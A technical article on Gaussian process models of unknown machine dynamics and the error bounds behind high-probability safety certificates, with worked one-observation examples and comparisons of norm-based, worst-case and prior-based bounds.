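# Gaussian process dynamics models and high-probability safety certificates

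## Learning unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process dynamics model is a statistical model of how a machine's state changes from one moment to the next. It gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, both of which improve with more data from the machine. Control engineers use these models when known physics only partly describes the machine's behavior, as with a robot arm whose exact masses nobody has measured. A safety certificate is a proved statement, often based on such a model, that the machine will meet its safety constraints with at least a stated probability, such as 99%, if certain assumptions hold.

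### The control problem

Time runs in discrete steps. The state x(t) collects what matters about the machine at step t (for a pendulum, its angle and angular velocity), and the input u(t) is what the controller applies, such as a motor torque. The state then follows

x(t+1) = h(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t)) + v(t).

Here h is a known nominal model, usually taken from physics; g is a fixed but unknown function that corrects h's errors; and v(t) is noise. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, simulated a pendulum and used a linearised model with too low a mass and no friction as h, so g had to account for the missing mass, the friction and the nonlinearity. Their dynamics have no v, and noise enters only when they measure the state. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning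 in model predictive control*, include v as process noise, drawn afresh at every step.

Uncertainty about g is called model uncertainty, and data can reduce it because g stays the same on every visit to a state. The process noise v takes a new value each time, so collecting more data does not remove it.

Safety is expressed as a constraint on states and inputs, for instance that the pendulum never falls over. Scampicchio and colleagues use a chance constraint, which requires the probability that the constraint holds at all times to reach a level the user chooses. In safe learning, the constraint applies even while the controller is collecting data. This is a problem because the controller needs to know that an action is safe before trying it, but the most direct way to find out what an action does in a given state is to try it there. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that safe learning is therefore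 impossible without further assumptions. They assume, among other things, that a starting controller already stabilises the system in some small region and that the dynamics have a finite Lipschitz constant (an upper limit on how fast a function can change with its input), so that observing one state gives some information about nearby states.

### From state transitions to regression data

Every step that the machine takes yields one data point about g. Write z(t) for the pair (x(t), u(t)). Since h is known, subtraction isolates the rest:

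y(t) = x(t+1) − h(x(t), u(t)) = g(z(t)) + v(t).

Learning the dynamics is now ordinary regression with inputs z(t) and targets y(t), where the process noise acts as noise on the targets. This reduction is exact only if the controller observes the full state without error, as Scampicchio and colleagues assume. If the state measurements are noisy, the regression inputs are noisy too, and the learner must estimate the states and dynamics together.

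The state usually has several components, but standard GP regression predicts a single number, so it is common to fit one GP per output component, all with the same inputs. Sometimes h gives part of the state exactly (for example, position follows from velocity), so only the rest needs a GP. If a certificate covers m components and may fail with probability at most δ overall, it is enough for each component to fail with probability at most δ/m.

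### The posterior mean and variance

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its mean function and kernel determine it completely, and most authors set the mean to zero for g. The kernel k(z, z') is the covariance between the function's values at z and z', so a large value means that knowing one closely determines the other. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, stress that choosing a kernel amounts to choosing how smooth the unknown function is. Draws from a GP with the squared exponential kernel are infinitely differentiable, while Matérn kernels have a parameter that sets a finite degree of smoothness.

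After n data points the distribution over functions is again a GP. Its mean μ and variance σ² at an input z are

μ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(z).

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the data inputs, and kₙ(z) is the column of kernel values between z and each data input. The column y holds the targets, λ is the user-specified noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one for each data point, with weights (K + λI)⁻¹y. A larger λ moves the mean away from the individual targets and towards zero. In the variance formula, k(z, z) is the prior variance, and the subtracted term is the reduction in variance from the data.

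The formula for σ² does not include the targets y, so when the kernel and λ are fixed, the uncertainty depends on where the machine has been but not on the outcomes observed there.

Kernels have adjustable constants called hyperparameters. The lengthscale sets how far apart two inputs can be before their function values become nearly unrelated, and the amplitude sets how large the function typically is. Practitioners mostly fit these constants, along with λ, by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the measured targets under the GP. This is the same as minimising yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y + log det(K + λI), where the quadratic term penalises a poor fit and the determinant term penalises a prior that spreads probability over too many possible datasets. The problem is not convex, and Scampicchio and colleagues warn that gradient methods can return unreliable answers because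 of local minima.

### One observation, worked through

Take a single input dimension, the kernel k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/2), noise variance λ = 0.01, and one observation, y = 1 at x = 0. K is then just the number 1, and the formulas shrink to

μ(x) = exp(−x²/2) / 1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²) / 1.01.

At x = 0 the mean is 0.99 and σ is 0.10. At x = 1 the kernel value is 0.607, so the mean is about 0.60 and σ about 0.80. At x = 3, three lengthscales from the observation, the observation has almost no effect on the prediction, so the mean drops to 0.01 and σ returns to 1.00, its value before any data.

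Repeating the measurement at x = 0 a hundred times reduces the uncertainty about g(0) from 0.10 to 0.01, but the next transition still has process noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = 1, σ hardly changes and can never fall below 0.795, however often the machine returns to x = 0. The controller has to go nearer to x = 1 to learn about it, which a safety constraint may forbid.

We set the lengthscale to 1 in this example. With a lengthscale of 2, the same observation gives σ = 0.48 at x = 1, and with 0.5 it gives σ = 0.99. The second error bar is about twice as wide, but the data fit both lengthscales equally well because the marginal likelihood of a single data point doesn't depend on the lengthscale.

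### The RKHS and its norm

Many certificates make no use of the idea that g is a random draw. They treat g as one fixed function and limit its size and roughness instead. The measure for this comes from the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions that the kernel defines. It starts from finite sums

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ),

with any centres xᵢ and any positive or negative weights αᵢ. The squared norm of such a sum is αᵀKα, where K holds the kernel values between the centres. Adding the limits of all sequences of sums that converge in this norm completes the space. The posterior mean above is itself a finite sum of this form, so it always belongs to the RKHS.

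Two functions show what the norm measures. Both use the same kernel as before, with centres at 0 and 0.5, where the kernel value is 0.88. The smooth function 0.53k(x, 0) + 0.53k(x, 0.5) equals 1 at both centres. Its squared norm is 0.53² + 2 · 0.53² · 0.88 + 0.53², or about 1.06, so its norm is 1.03. The rough function 8.51k(x, 0) − 8.51k(x, 0.5) equals 1 at the left centre and −1 at the right one. Its norm is 4.13, the smallest of any function in the space that takes those two values. A function in the space that goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.1 has a norm of at least 20.

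Some smooth functions have no finite RKHS norm. Kanagawa and colleagues give an equivalent formula for the squared norm, which integrates the squared Fourier transform of f, divided by the Fourier transform of the kernel, over all frequencies. For the squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1, a bump exp(−x²/(2s²)) of height 1 and width s has squared norm s²/√(2s² − 1). The norm is 1 for s = 1 and 1.26 for s = 0.75, but the integral diverges when s ≤ 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. A bump of width 0.7 therefore lies outside the space, even though it is infinitely differentiable. The RKHS of a Matérn kernel is larger and contains every function with enough square-integrable derivatives.

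The norm matters to safety because a bound on it turns σ into an error bound. For data without noise, Kanagawa and colleagues show that σ(x) is the largest error the posterior mean can make at x over all functions of norm at most 1, so for a function of norm at most B the error is at most Bσ(x). Noise adds another term to the bound, which comes from proofs for a fixed function of known norm.

### Why σ alone is no certificate

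The 95% probability associated with the interval μ ± 2σ applies to a single input fixed in advance. A controller visits many inputs and needs the interval to hold at all of them, which is one reason that keeping the machine safe for every value inside the interval does not guarantee safety with 95% probability. For example, suppose the prior is exactly right and consider a pendulum with two state components and one torque, so three input dimensions. A grid with five points per axis, spaced three lengthscales apart, has 125 points whose values are almost independent before any data arrive. The chance that all 125 values lie within two standard deviations of their means is about 0.3%. A controller that optimises its actions can make the problem worse, since it may favour inputs where the model's errors are optimistic.

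The other problem is that σ is calculated assuming the prior is correct. In the single-observation example, the true function could be 3.50k(x, 0) − 4.12k(x, 1). It equals 1 at x = 0, which matches the measurement, and −2 at x = 1, where the GP gives 0.60 ± 0.80. The error is more than three standard deviations. The measurement does not exclude this function, although assuming an RKHS norm of at most 2 would, since its norm is 3.43. A wrong kernel is not always harmful. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) shows that a bound of this type holds unchanged if the RKHS of the true function is contained in the one used for regression and its functions have no larger norm there. Otherwise, the paper uses a different uncertainty set, whose size also depends on the measured values.

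### The inequality a certificate needs

What safety proofs use in place of a pointwise interval is a uniform bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) for all inputs z at once.

Here β is the confidence multiplier and δ is the failure probability. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a stronger version that also holds simultaneously for every number of measurements, with μ, σ and β updated as data arrive. A learning controller needs this version because it uses the model repeatedly and chooses each new measurement based on earlier ones.

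With probability 1 − δ, the true g lies between μ − βσ and μ + βσ everywhere. The controller can then treat that band as a known limit and check the worst case within it, so the rest of the argument about model uncertainty needs no further probability. Any process noise needs separate treatment.

The certificate is then reliable only if β is large enough. In the one-observation example, suppose that h is zero, there is no noise, and the next state must stay above −1.5. At x = 1, the band for β = 2 extends down to −0.99, so the step passes as safe. For β = 3, it extends down to −1.79, so the controller must reject the step. If the true function is the one of norm 3.43 from above, the next state is −2, and the step that passed with β = 2 violates the constraint.

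There are two main ways to justify a value of β. One assumes that g is fixed and has RKHS norm at most B, and computes β from B, the noise level and the data. The other assumes that g is a draw from the GP prior, as *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) does. These assumptions are not equivalent. Kanagawa and colleagues recall that, for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, a draw from the GP lies outside the kernel's RKHS with probability one.

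Practice is less rigorous than either. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove their theorem with a β built from a norm bound, but found that value too conservative for learning from little data, so they fixed β = 2 in their simulation. They say that this gives high probability at each state, but not jointly over the state space. Scampicchio and colleagues call the usual choice of β heuristic because it depends on quantities, such as the norm, that users rarely know and cannot easily bound from finite data.

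Proofs, simulations and robot trials provide evidence about whether a certificate holds with its stated probability. Proofs derive β from listed assumptions and extend the resulting bound to whole trajectories. In simulations, the experimenter knows g and can count how often a bound fails, which is enough to refute a certificate with wrong constants. Robot trials apply the same methods to machines for which nobody knows g, its norm or the right kernel.

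## Proofs of error bounds for a fixed function of known norm

A proof of the uniform bound needs the norm bound B on the fixed function g and an assumption about the noise, usually that it is R-sub-Gaussian. This means that the noise has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. More precisely, given everything that happened before measurement i, the noise εᵢ satisfies E[exp(sεᵢ)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2) for every real number s. Zero-mean noise bounded between −R and R satisfies this condition.

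### Splitting the error into bias and noise

Suppose the machine has produced n measurements yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + εᵢ. The posterior mean at an input x is a weighted sum of the targets, with weights w = (K + λI)⁻¹kₙ(x). The error therefore has two parts:

g(x) − μ(x) = [g(x) − Σ wᵢg(xᵢ)] − Σ wᵢεᵢ.

The bracket is the bias, which is the error that the same weights would give on noise-free data. In an RKHS, the value g(x) equals the inner product of g with the kernel function k(·, x). The bias is thus the inner product of g with the function k(·, x) − Σ wᵢk(·, xᵢ), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most B times the norm of that function. The squared norm works out as

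k(x, x) − 2wᵀkₙ(x) + wᵀKw = σ²(x) − λ‖w‖²,

so the bias is at most Bσ(x). This part involves no probability at all.

The noise part, Σ wᵢεᵢ, is harder because the bound has to hold at every x, and the weights change with x. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz separates the two:

|Σ wᵢεᵢ| ≤ (σ(x)/√λ) · √(εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε).

The last factor does not contain x, so a limit on that one number covers all inputs. The limit comes from a self-normalised inequality, so called because the matrix that scales the noise comes from the same data as the noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every n at once,

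εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε ≤ 2R² ln(√det(I + K/λ) / δ).

To see why, pick any fixed function q and multiply together the factors exp(q(xᵢ)εᵢ/R − q(xᵢ)²/2), one for each measurement. The sub-Gaussian condition with s = q(xᵢ)/R gives every factor an expected value of at most 1, given the past. The running product is then like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and never gets favourable odds. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such processes, gives a probability of at most δ that the fortune ever reaches 1/δ. The same holds for an average of these products over many functions q. Averaging over draws of q from a GP with kernel k/λ produces a closed formula,

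exp(εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε / (2R²)) / √det(I + K/λ),

and taking logarithms gives the inequality. The GP is only a device for averaging here, and g itself is never random.

Adding the two parts gives the multiplier

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ) / δ)).

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) derive a bound of this kind from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis and note that machine learning researchers have rarely used it.

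### The one-observation example again

The earlier example has λ = 0.01 and one measurement, y = 1 at x = 0. If R = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and B = 2, then R/√λ is 1 and the determinant is 101, so the noise term is √(2 ln(10.05/0.01)) = 3.72 and β is about 5.7. At x = 1, where σ is 0.80, the half-width is about 4.6, compared with 1.6 for the customary 2σ.

A function of norm at most B never exceeds B√k(x, x) in absolute value, so the norm bound alone confines g(1) to the interval from −2 to 2. The band at x = 1 runs from −3.96 to 5.16, which is wider than this interval that requires no data. At x = 0 the band is narrower, at 0.99 ± 0.57.

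Most of the excess at x = 1 comes from the noise term. The single weight there is 0.60, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the posterior mean by about 0.06. The second Cauchy–Schwarz step replaces R‖w‖ = 0.06 with Rσ(x)/√λ = 0.80, and multiplying by 3.72 gives a noise allowance of almost 3. Far from the data, σ is large but the noise barely affects the prediction, so a bound of the form βσ overstates the error due to noise.

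### Inputs that the learner chooses from past data

In a dynamical system, the process noise at one step affects the next state, so a learning controller's inputs depend on earlier noise even before it makes any choices. The weights w therefore depend on the noise too. The usual tail bounds for a weighted sum of independent noise terms assume fixed weights, so they do not apply.

The proof above still holds in this case. The bias bound is algebraic and holds however the controller chooses the inputs. The noise bound requires only that the controller fix xᵢ before εᵢ occurs. Then q(xᵢ) is a constant when we take the expected value over εᵢ, and the factor still has a mean of at most 1. Ville's inequality covers the whole run, so we don't need to divide δ among the time steps, and the controller may use the data to decide when to stop collecting more.

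The literature disagrees on whether these bounds remain valid when users discard data to save computation. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe write in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that training on a subset of the data requires no change to the bound. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) object in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* that probabilistic bounds of this type allow only datasets that grow. Validity seems to depend on when the user selects the data. If a rule decides whether to keep a measurement before its noise occurs, for instance by looking at σ at the new input, the product omits some factors and the proof still holds. This argument does not cover a rule that deletes old points later based on where the machine has gone since, because that choice depends on the noise in those points.

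### From the maximum information gain to a computable β

The first bound of this form came out of research on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes a noisy reward. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues proved it in 2010 for bounded noise. Their β contains a quantity called the maximum information gain. For a given set of n inputs, the information gain is

½ ln det(I + K/λ),

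the mutual information between the function and its n measurements if the function were a draw from the GP prior and the noise were normal with variance λ. The maximum information gain γₙ is the largest value that any n inputs in the domain can produce. It depends on the kernel, λ, the domain and n, so one knows it before collecting any data. That suits bandit theory, which predicts how a learner's performance will develop over many rounds.

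In 2017 Chowdhury and Gopalan extended the result to sub-Gaussian noise and brought the numerical constants down. As Fiedler and colleagues state it, their multiplier at round n is

β = B + R√(2(γₙ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

for λ of at least 1. The self-normalised β has almost the same structure, since ln(√det(I + K/λ)/δ) is the information gain of the actual inputs plus ln(1/δ). What differs is mainly the use of the maximum.

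A bound that uses the maximum information gain γₙ can be much looser than one that uses the information gain of the collected data. Suppose a machine measures at x = 0 a hundred times, with the kernel and noise of the example. The information gain is then 4.6 and the self-normalised β is 6.3. For a hundred inputs so far apart that their function values are unrelated, the information gain would be 231 and β would be 23.7. A bound based on γₙ has to allow for the second dataset even when the machine collected the first. γₙ is also hard to calculate, because the known upper limits for standard kernels are asymptotic and so of little help with a dataset of fixed size.

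Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe removed the maximum information gain γₙ from the bound in 2021. They observed that a controller uses its error bound only after the data have been collected, so they followed Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof but left out the step that replaces the log determinant with γₙ. Anyone can compute the log determinant from K, even for custom kernels for which nobody has derived limits on γₙ.

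The formula they print, β = B + R√(ln det(K + λ̄I) − 2 ln δ) with λ̄ = max{1, λ}, omits the factor 1/√λ that appears in their proof. The omission is harmless for λ ≥ 1 but makes β too small when λ is small. In the one-observation example, the printed formula gives β = 2.3 instead of 5.7. If the noise is normal and the true function is zero everywhere, the error at x = 0 alone then exceeds βσ with probability 2%, twice the failure probability δ allowed for all inputs together.

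In their simulation, the authors generated 50 functions of norm 2 and, for each, 10,000 datasets of 50 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, using λ = 0.5. With the squared exponential kernel, β averaged 4.20 for δ = 0.1 and 4.88 for δ = 0.0001. The increase is small because δ enters through a logarithm under a square root. The true function stayed inside the band in every dataset. Including the missing factor would have widened the bands, so it would not have changed this result. The theorem permits failures in up to 10% of datasets at δ = 0.1, so their absence suggests that the bound is loose, at least for functions like those in the simulation. The authors warn that their way of generating functions may miss the unfavourable ones.

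### Worst-case bounds for bounded noise

When an engineer knows a hard limit ē on the size of the measurement error, the error bound does not need probability. Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, look for the largest and smallest values that a function can take at x if its norm is at most B and it passes within ē of every measurement. These two values give the tightest valid bound possible from this information.

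This is a search over an infinite-dimensional space, but it reduces to a finite one. Split a candidate function into a combination of the kernel functions centred at x and the data inputs, and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder changes none of the values that matter and only uses up norm, so the best candidate has no remainder. The unknowns are then just the function's values c₁, …, cₙ at the data inputs and c₀ at x. Stack these n + 1 values in a vector v and write K₊ for the kernel matrix of the same n + 1 inputs. The upper limit is the largest c₀ subject to

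vᵀK₊⁻¹v ≤ B² and |cᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ē for every measurement i.

This is a convex problem, so standard solvers find its global optimum. The lower limit needs a second run.

In the one-observation example with ē = 0.1, the measurement puts g(0) between 0.9 and 1.1, and the norm bound of 2 then puts g(1) between −0.87 and 2.00. If the noise also has zero mean, it is 0.1-sub-Gaussian, so the earlier probabilistic band from −3.96 to 5.16 is also valid, but much wider. In the safety check that required the next state to stay above −1.5, the controller rejects the step if it uses the probabilistic band and accepts it if it uses the worst-case band. The accepted step is certain to meet the requirement if B and ē are right.

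The noise may be biased, correlated or even chosen by an adversary, because the proof assumes nothing about its distribution beyond the bound ē. New data can narrow the interval but never widen it. Two measurements at the same input whose errors are +ē and −ē determine the function's value there exactly. The main weakness is the need to assume a value for ē, since normally distributed noise has no such bound. Scharnhorst and colleagues note that a new measurement can contradict the assumed value, in which case the optimisation has no solution and the user must raise ē.

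They also give a closed-form bound that avoids solving the two problems at every input. It is looser, partly because it adds two worst cases that may come from different noise sequences. To compare the methods, they took 100 noisy samples of a known function of two variables, a component of a chaotic map with a sine term added, and averaged the distance between the upper and lower limits. The GP bound in the comparison is the one Berkenkamp and colleagues use in their theorem. It contains the information gain and was set at 99% confidence.

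| Noise limit ē | Norm bound B | Inputs | Optimal bound | Closed-form bound | GP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | grid | 6.2 | 11.1 | 604.5 |
| 1 | 1,200 | random | 14.6 | 64.8 | 643.2 |
| 5 | 1,200 | grid | 20.3 | 49.2 | 1,090.2 |
| 5 | 1,200 | random | 40.0 | 312.4 | 1,117.0 |
| 5 | 2,400 | grid | 24.4 | 50.5 | 2,158.2 |

The ranking was the same in all 18 settings they tried, even though they favoured the GP bound by using the information gain of the actual inputs instead of the maximum. They attribute the gap mainly to the product of B and σ. The last row supports this explanation, since doubling B almost doubles the GP width but increases the optimal width by about a fifth.

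The 1,090 depends on the choice of λ, however, and isn't a limit of probabilistic bounds in general. With ē = 5 and B = 1,200, the noise contributes at most about 32 to β, so nearly all the width is Bσ. The GP in the comparison uses a kernel of amplitude 1 and a λ equal to the noise variance, about 3.8, so the data reduce σ rather slowly. The self-normalised bound is valid for any positive λ, whatever the true noise variance. With such a large norm and modest noise, a far smaller λ would shrink Bσ but increase the noise term.

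The choice between the two worst-case bounds can determine whether a control sequence can be certified. Scharnhorst and colleagues checked planned control sequences for a simulated chemical reactor step by step against limits on two concentrations. The closed-form bound gave regions with an average area of 0.178 and failed to certify one of the sequences, because its lower bound on one concentration fell below the permitted minimum. The optimal bound gave regions with an average area of 0.074 and certified that sequence.

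### A worst-case bound in the form of a GP bound

Two constrained optimisations per input are awkward inside a controller that is itself optimising over inputs. Lahr and colleagues published an equivalent form in March 2026 that looks like an ordinary GP bound. Give each measurement j its own regression noise variance λⱼ, put these on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, and compute μ and σ with Λ in place of λI. If the error of measurement j is at most ēⱼ, then g(x) lies within βσ(x) of μ(x), where

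β² = B² + Σ ēⱼ²/λⱼ − yᵀ(K + Λ)⁻¹y.

The sum of the first two terms bounds the squared norm of g plus the weighted squared noise Σ εⱼ²/λⱼ. Among all combinations of function and noise that reproduce the data, the posterior mean and its residuals minimize this total, with value yᵀ(K + Λ)⁻¹y. The difference between the bound and this minimum limits how far g can be from the posterior mean.

The λⱼ no longer describe the noise. They are free parameters, and every positive choice gives a valid bound. The best choice for a given x, which may be a limit where some λⱼ goes to zero or infinity, gives the optimal bound of Scharnhorst and colleagues. In the one-observation example, λ = 0.01 gives β² = 4 + 1 − 0.99, so β is 2.00 and the lower limit at x = 1 is −1.00. Raising λ to 0.045 moves the lower limit to −0.87, the optimum. (That the customary β = 2 turns up here is an accident of the numbers.)

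Lahr and colleagues prove that any point where the gradient vanishes is a global optimum, so plain gradient methods can tune the λⱼ. A controller can include the λⱼ among its decision variables, and the bound remains valid if it stops optimizing early. This is useful because exact computation becomes slow as the dataset grows. In their simulated example, which estimates the effect of tilt on a quadrotor's acceleration in wind, a general-purpose solver needed 0.66 seconds on average with 100 data points and about 300 seconds with 1,000.

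Their theorem also includes a 2025 result for noise of bounded energy, where the user knows a limit on Σ εⱼ² but not on each error. One shared noise variance is then enough, and the optimal bound can be found by optimising over a single number. The 2026 version adds functions with several outputs and ellipsoidal noise limits, which can describe disturbances such as wind that can blow harder horizontally than vertically.

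### Probabilistic bounds that keep bias and noise apart

Hard limits on the noise are not always available, and the wrong shape of the βσ band is not an inevitable cost of using probability. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also prove a bound that skips the second Cauchy–Schwarz step and keeps the norm of the weights:

Bσ(x) + R‖w‖ · √(n + 2√(n ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

In the one-observation example, this bound has a half-width of 1.8 at x = 1, compared with 4.6 for the self-normalised bound. However, it requires inputs that do not depend on the noise, and the factor multiplying R‖w‖ grows like √n.

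In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (May 2026), Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues took the separation further. They keep the exact norm from the bias calculation, √(σ²(x) − λ‖w‖²), and multiply it by B. For the noise part, they lay a grid over the domain and bound Σ wᵢεᵢ at each grid point with a tail inequality suited to the noise. A small extra term covers the inputs between grid points and requires a bounded domain and a kernel that does not change too abruptly. For most types of noise, the number of grid points enters the bound under a logarithm, so a very fine grid widens it only slightly. For inputs between −3 and 3, their sub-Gaussian formula gives a half-width of about 2.0 at x = 1 in the example.

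Only the tail inequality depends on the noise distribution, and Teutsch and colleagues give four versions of it. The first two cover sub-Gaussian noise and bounded noise. The third covers sub-exponential noise, which has heavier tails and fits, for example, the errors of wind power forecasts. In this version, the allowance for rare events can grow with ln(1/δ) instead of its square root. The fourth assumes only that the variance is bounded, and it gives a much weaker result because the noise term grows like 1/√δ and like the square root of the number of grid points. Reducing the failure probability from 1% to 0.01% multiplies that term by ten. A further result allows correlated sub-Gaussian noise.

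The main theorem assumes independent, identically distributed noise, and its proof starts from tail inequalities for a weighted sum, which ordinarily treat the weights as fixed. When a learning controller chooses inputs from past data, the weights depend on earlier noise, so the theorem may not apply. The self-normalised bound explicitly covers this case, which makes it the safer basis for trajectory data, even though it is wider.

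Teutsch and colleagues credit two earlier attempts at the same separation. Reed and colleagues (2025) worked on noise with bounded support, and Molodchyk and colleagues (2025) on Wiener kernel regression, a variant of kernel regression that handles the contribution of the noise separately. Teutsch and colleagues object that neither group's bounds hold uniformly over the inputs. Molodchyk is also an author of the 2026 paper, so the group is partly correcting its own work.

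The objection limits how the earlier bounds can be used but does not make them wrong. A pointwise bound is enough for an operating point that an engineer fixed in advance, but not for a controller that searches the whole domain. The objection cannot apply to a deterministic bound, which holds at every input if the noise stays within its limits, and Teutsch and colleagues themselves list Reed and colleagues among those who have proved such bounds. Making a bound uniform need not widen it much. At x = 1 in the example, a sub-Gaussian bound for that single input has a half-width of 1.8, compared with 2.0 for the bound that holds on the whole interval.

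## Proofs of error bounds for a function drawn from the prior

Norm-based proofs need a number B that engineers rarely know. In *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, Armin Lederer, Jonas Umlauft and Sandra Hirche avoid B by assuming that g is drawn from the GP prior and that the measurement noise is independent and normal with known variance λ. The kernel then determines the distribution of g, so the proof doesn't need a bound on its norm. However, λ must be the true noise variance, whereas in the norm-based bounds it could be chosen freely.

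### From a grid to every input

Under these assumptions, and given the data, the error g(x) − μ(x) at a fixed input x is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(x). A normal variable lies more than β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2). The rest of the proof extends this bound to all inputs in a bounded set.

Lay a grid over the set so that every input has a grid point within distance τ, and let M(τ) be the number of points this takes. The chance that the error exceeds βσ at one or more grid points is at most the sum of the separate chances, M(τ)·exp(−β²/2). Setting this union bound equal to δ gives

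β = √(2 ln(M(τ)/δ)).

Now take any input x and its nearest grid point x'. Between the two, g changes by at most L_g τ, where L_g is its Lipschitz constant. The posterior mean changes by at most L_μ τ, and σ by at most some amount ω(τ). Adding these allowances to the bound at x' gives the theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) + γ(τ) for all x at once, with γ(τ) = (L_g + L_μ)τ + βω(τ).

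The proof supplies two of the three constants from the data and the kernel's own Lipschitz constant L_k:

L_μ ≤ L_k √n ‖(K + λI)⁻¹y‖ and ω(τ) ≤ √(2τL_k(1 + n‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖ max k)).

Only L_g has to come from elsewhere. Later control papers use the theorem as a ready-made lemma, as *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* (2025) does.

### The size of the multiplier

For a cube with edge length r in d dimensions, the paper bounds M(τ) by (1 + r/τ)^d. On the unit interval with τ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this gives 1,001 grid points and β = 4.8. The four-dimensional unit cube needs about a trillion points, but β rises only to 8.0. The number of points grows exponentially with the dimension, but its logarithm grows linearly, and taking the square root reduces the growth to about √d. The formula uses only the number of points, so nobody has to build the grid.

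The count comes from a square grid of spacing τ. In more than four dimensions, this grid leaves gaps wider than the proof allows. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, use (r√d/(2τ))^d instead, which gives a β of about 12.5 in ten dimensions.

The paper's simulations used τ = 10⁻⁸ and larger domains. These settings imply a β of about 9.6 for a system with two state variables and about 13 for a simulated robot arm with four. Both values are far above the β = 2 that Berkenkamp and colleagues used in practice.

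The theorem covers one dataset. It holds however the controller chose the inputs and decided when to stop, because the posterior depends only on the measurements collected. To cover every intermediate model too, the paper divides δ among the sample sizes in proportion to 1/n², since the proof has no counterpart to Ville's inequality. On the unit interval, this raises β after 100 measurements from 4.8 to 6.5. Teutsch and colleagues split δ the same way for fixed functions. *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (2026) also refines the grid as data arrive, with spacing 1/(dn) after n measurements, which adds only logarithmic growth.

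### A Lipschitz constant from the prior

According to the paper, simplified physical models often give a limit on L_g. Strictly speaking, a fixed limit contradicts the assumption that g is drawn from the prior. Under the prior, the slope at any input is normally distributed, so it exceeds any fixed limit with positive probability.

As an alternative, the paper derives L_g from the prior itself. If the kernel is smooth enough, each partial derivative of a draw is also a draw from a GP, whose kernel is a second derivative of the original one. The proof bounds the expected maximum of this derivative process with Dudley's entropy integral, which depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the input set. The Borell–TIS inequality then bounds the probability that the actual maximum exceeds the expected one by a given amount. A union bound over the d partial derivatives gives an L_g that holds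 with probability at least 1 − δ_L. This requires a kernel with continuous partial derivatives up to the fourth order, which excludes the rougher Matérn kernels.

A certificate that uses this constant can fail with probability up to δ + δ_L. *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) reuses the result but omits δ_L from its formulas, noting that readers need to account for it.

The constant is also very conservative. In the paper's simulation, it was 10 to 100 times too large. For the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 on the unit interval and δ_L = 0.01, the formula gives 38. Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of times a smooth random function crosses a level, shows that 3 would be enough. The 2021 version lowers 38 to 31 and grows much more slowly with the size of the domain, which enters through a logarithm. On an interval of length 100, the old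 formula gives about 350 and the new one about 41.

### What the continuity term adds

An overly large Lipschitz constant does little to loosen the error bound, because a finer grid shrinks the constant's contribution and raises β only slightly. The one-observation example from the earlier sections (y = 1 at x = 0, λ = 0.01) shows this trade-off on the unit interval for δ = 0.01 and L_g = 38.

| Spacing τ | β | γ(τ) | Half-width at x = 0 | Half-width at x = 1 |
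|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.3 | 1.05 | 1.48 | 4.5 |
| 10⁻³ | 4.8 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 4.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 4.6 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.8 | 0.001 | 0.68 | 5.4 |

No single grid spacing τ is best everywhere. Near the data σ is small, so γ matters and a fine grid makes the band narrower. Far from the data, a fine grid makes the band wider because the increase in β outweighs the reduction in γ. Lederer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the best choice of τ open. The self-normalised bound with B = 2 had a half-width of 4.6 at x = 1, so replacing the norm bound with a prior does not make the band much narrower here.

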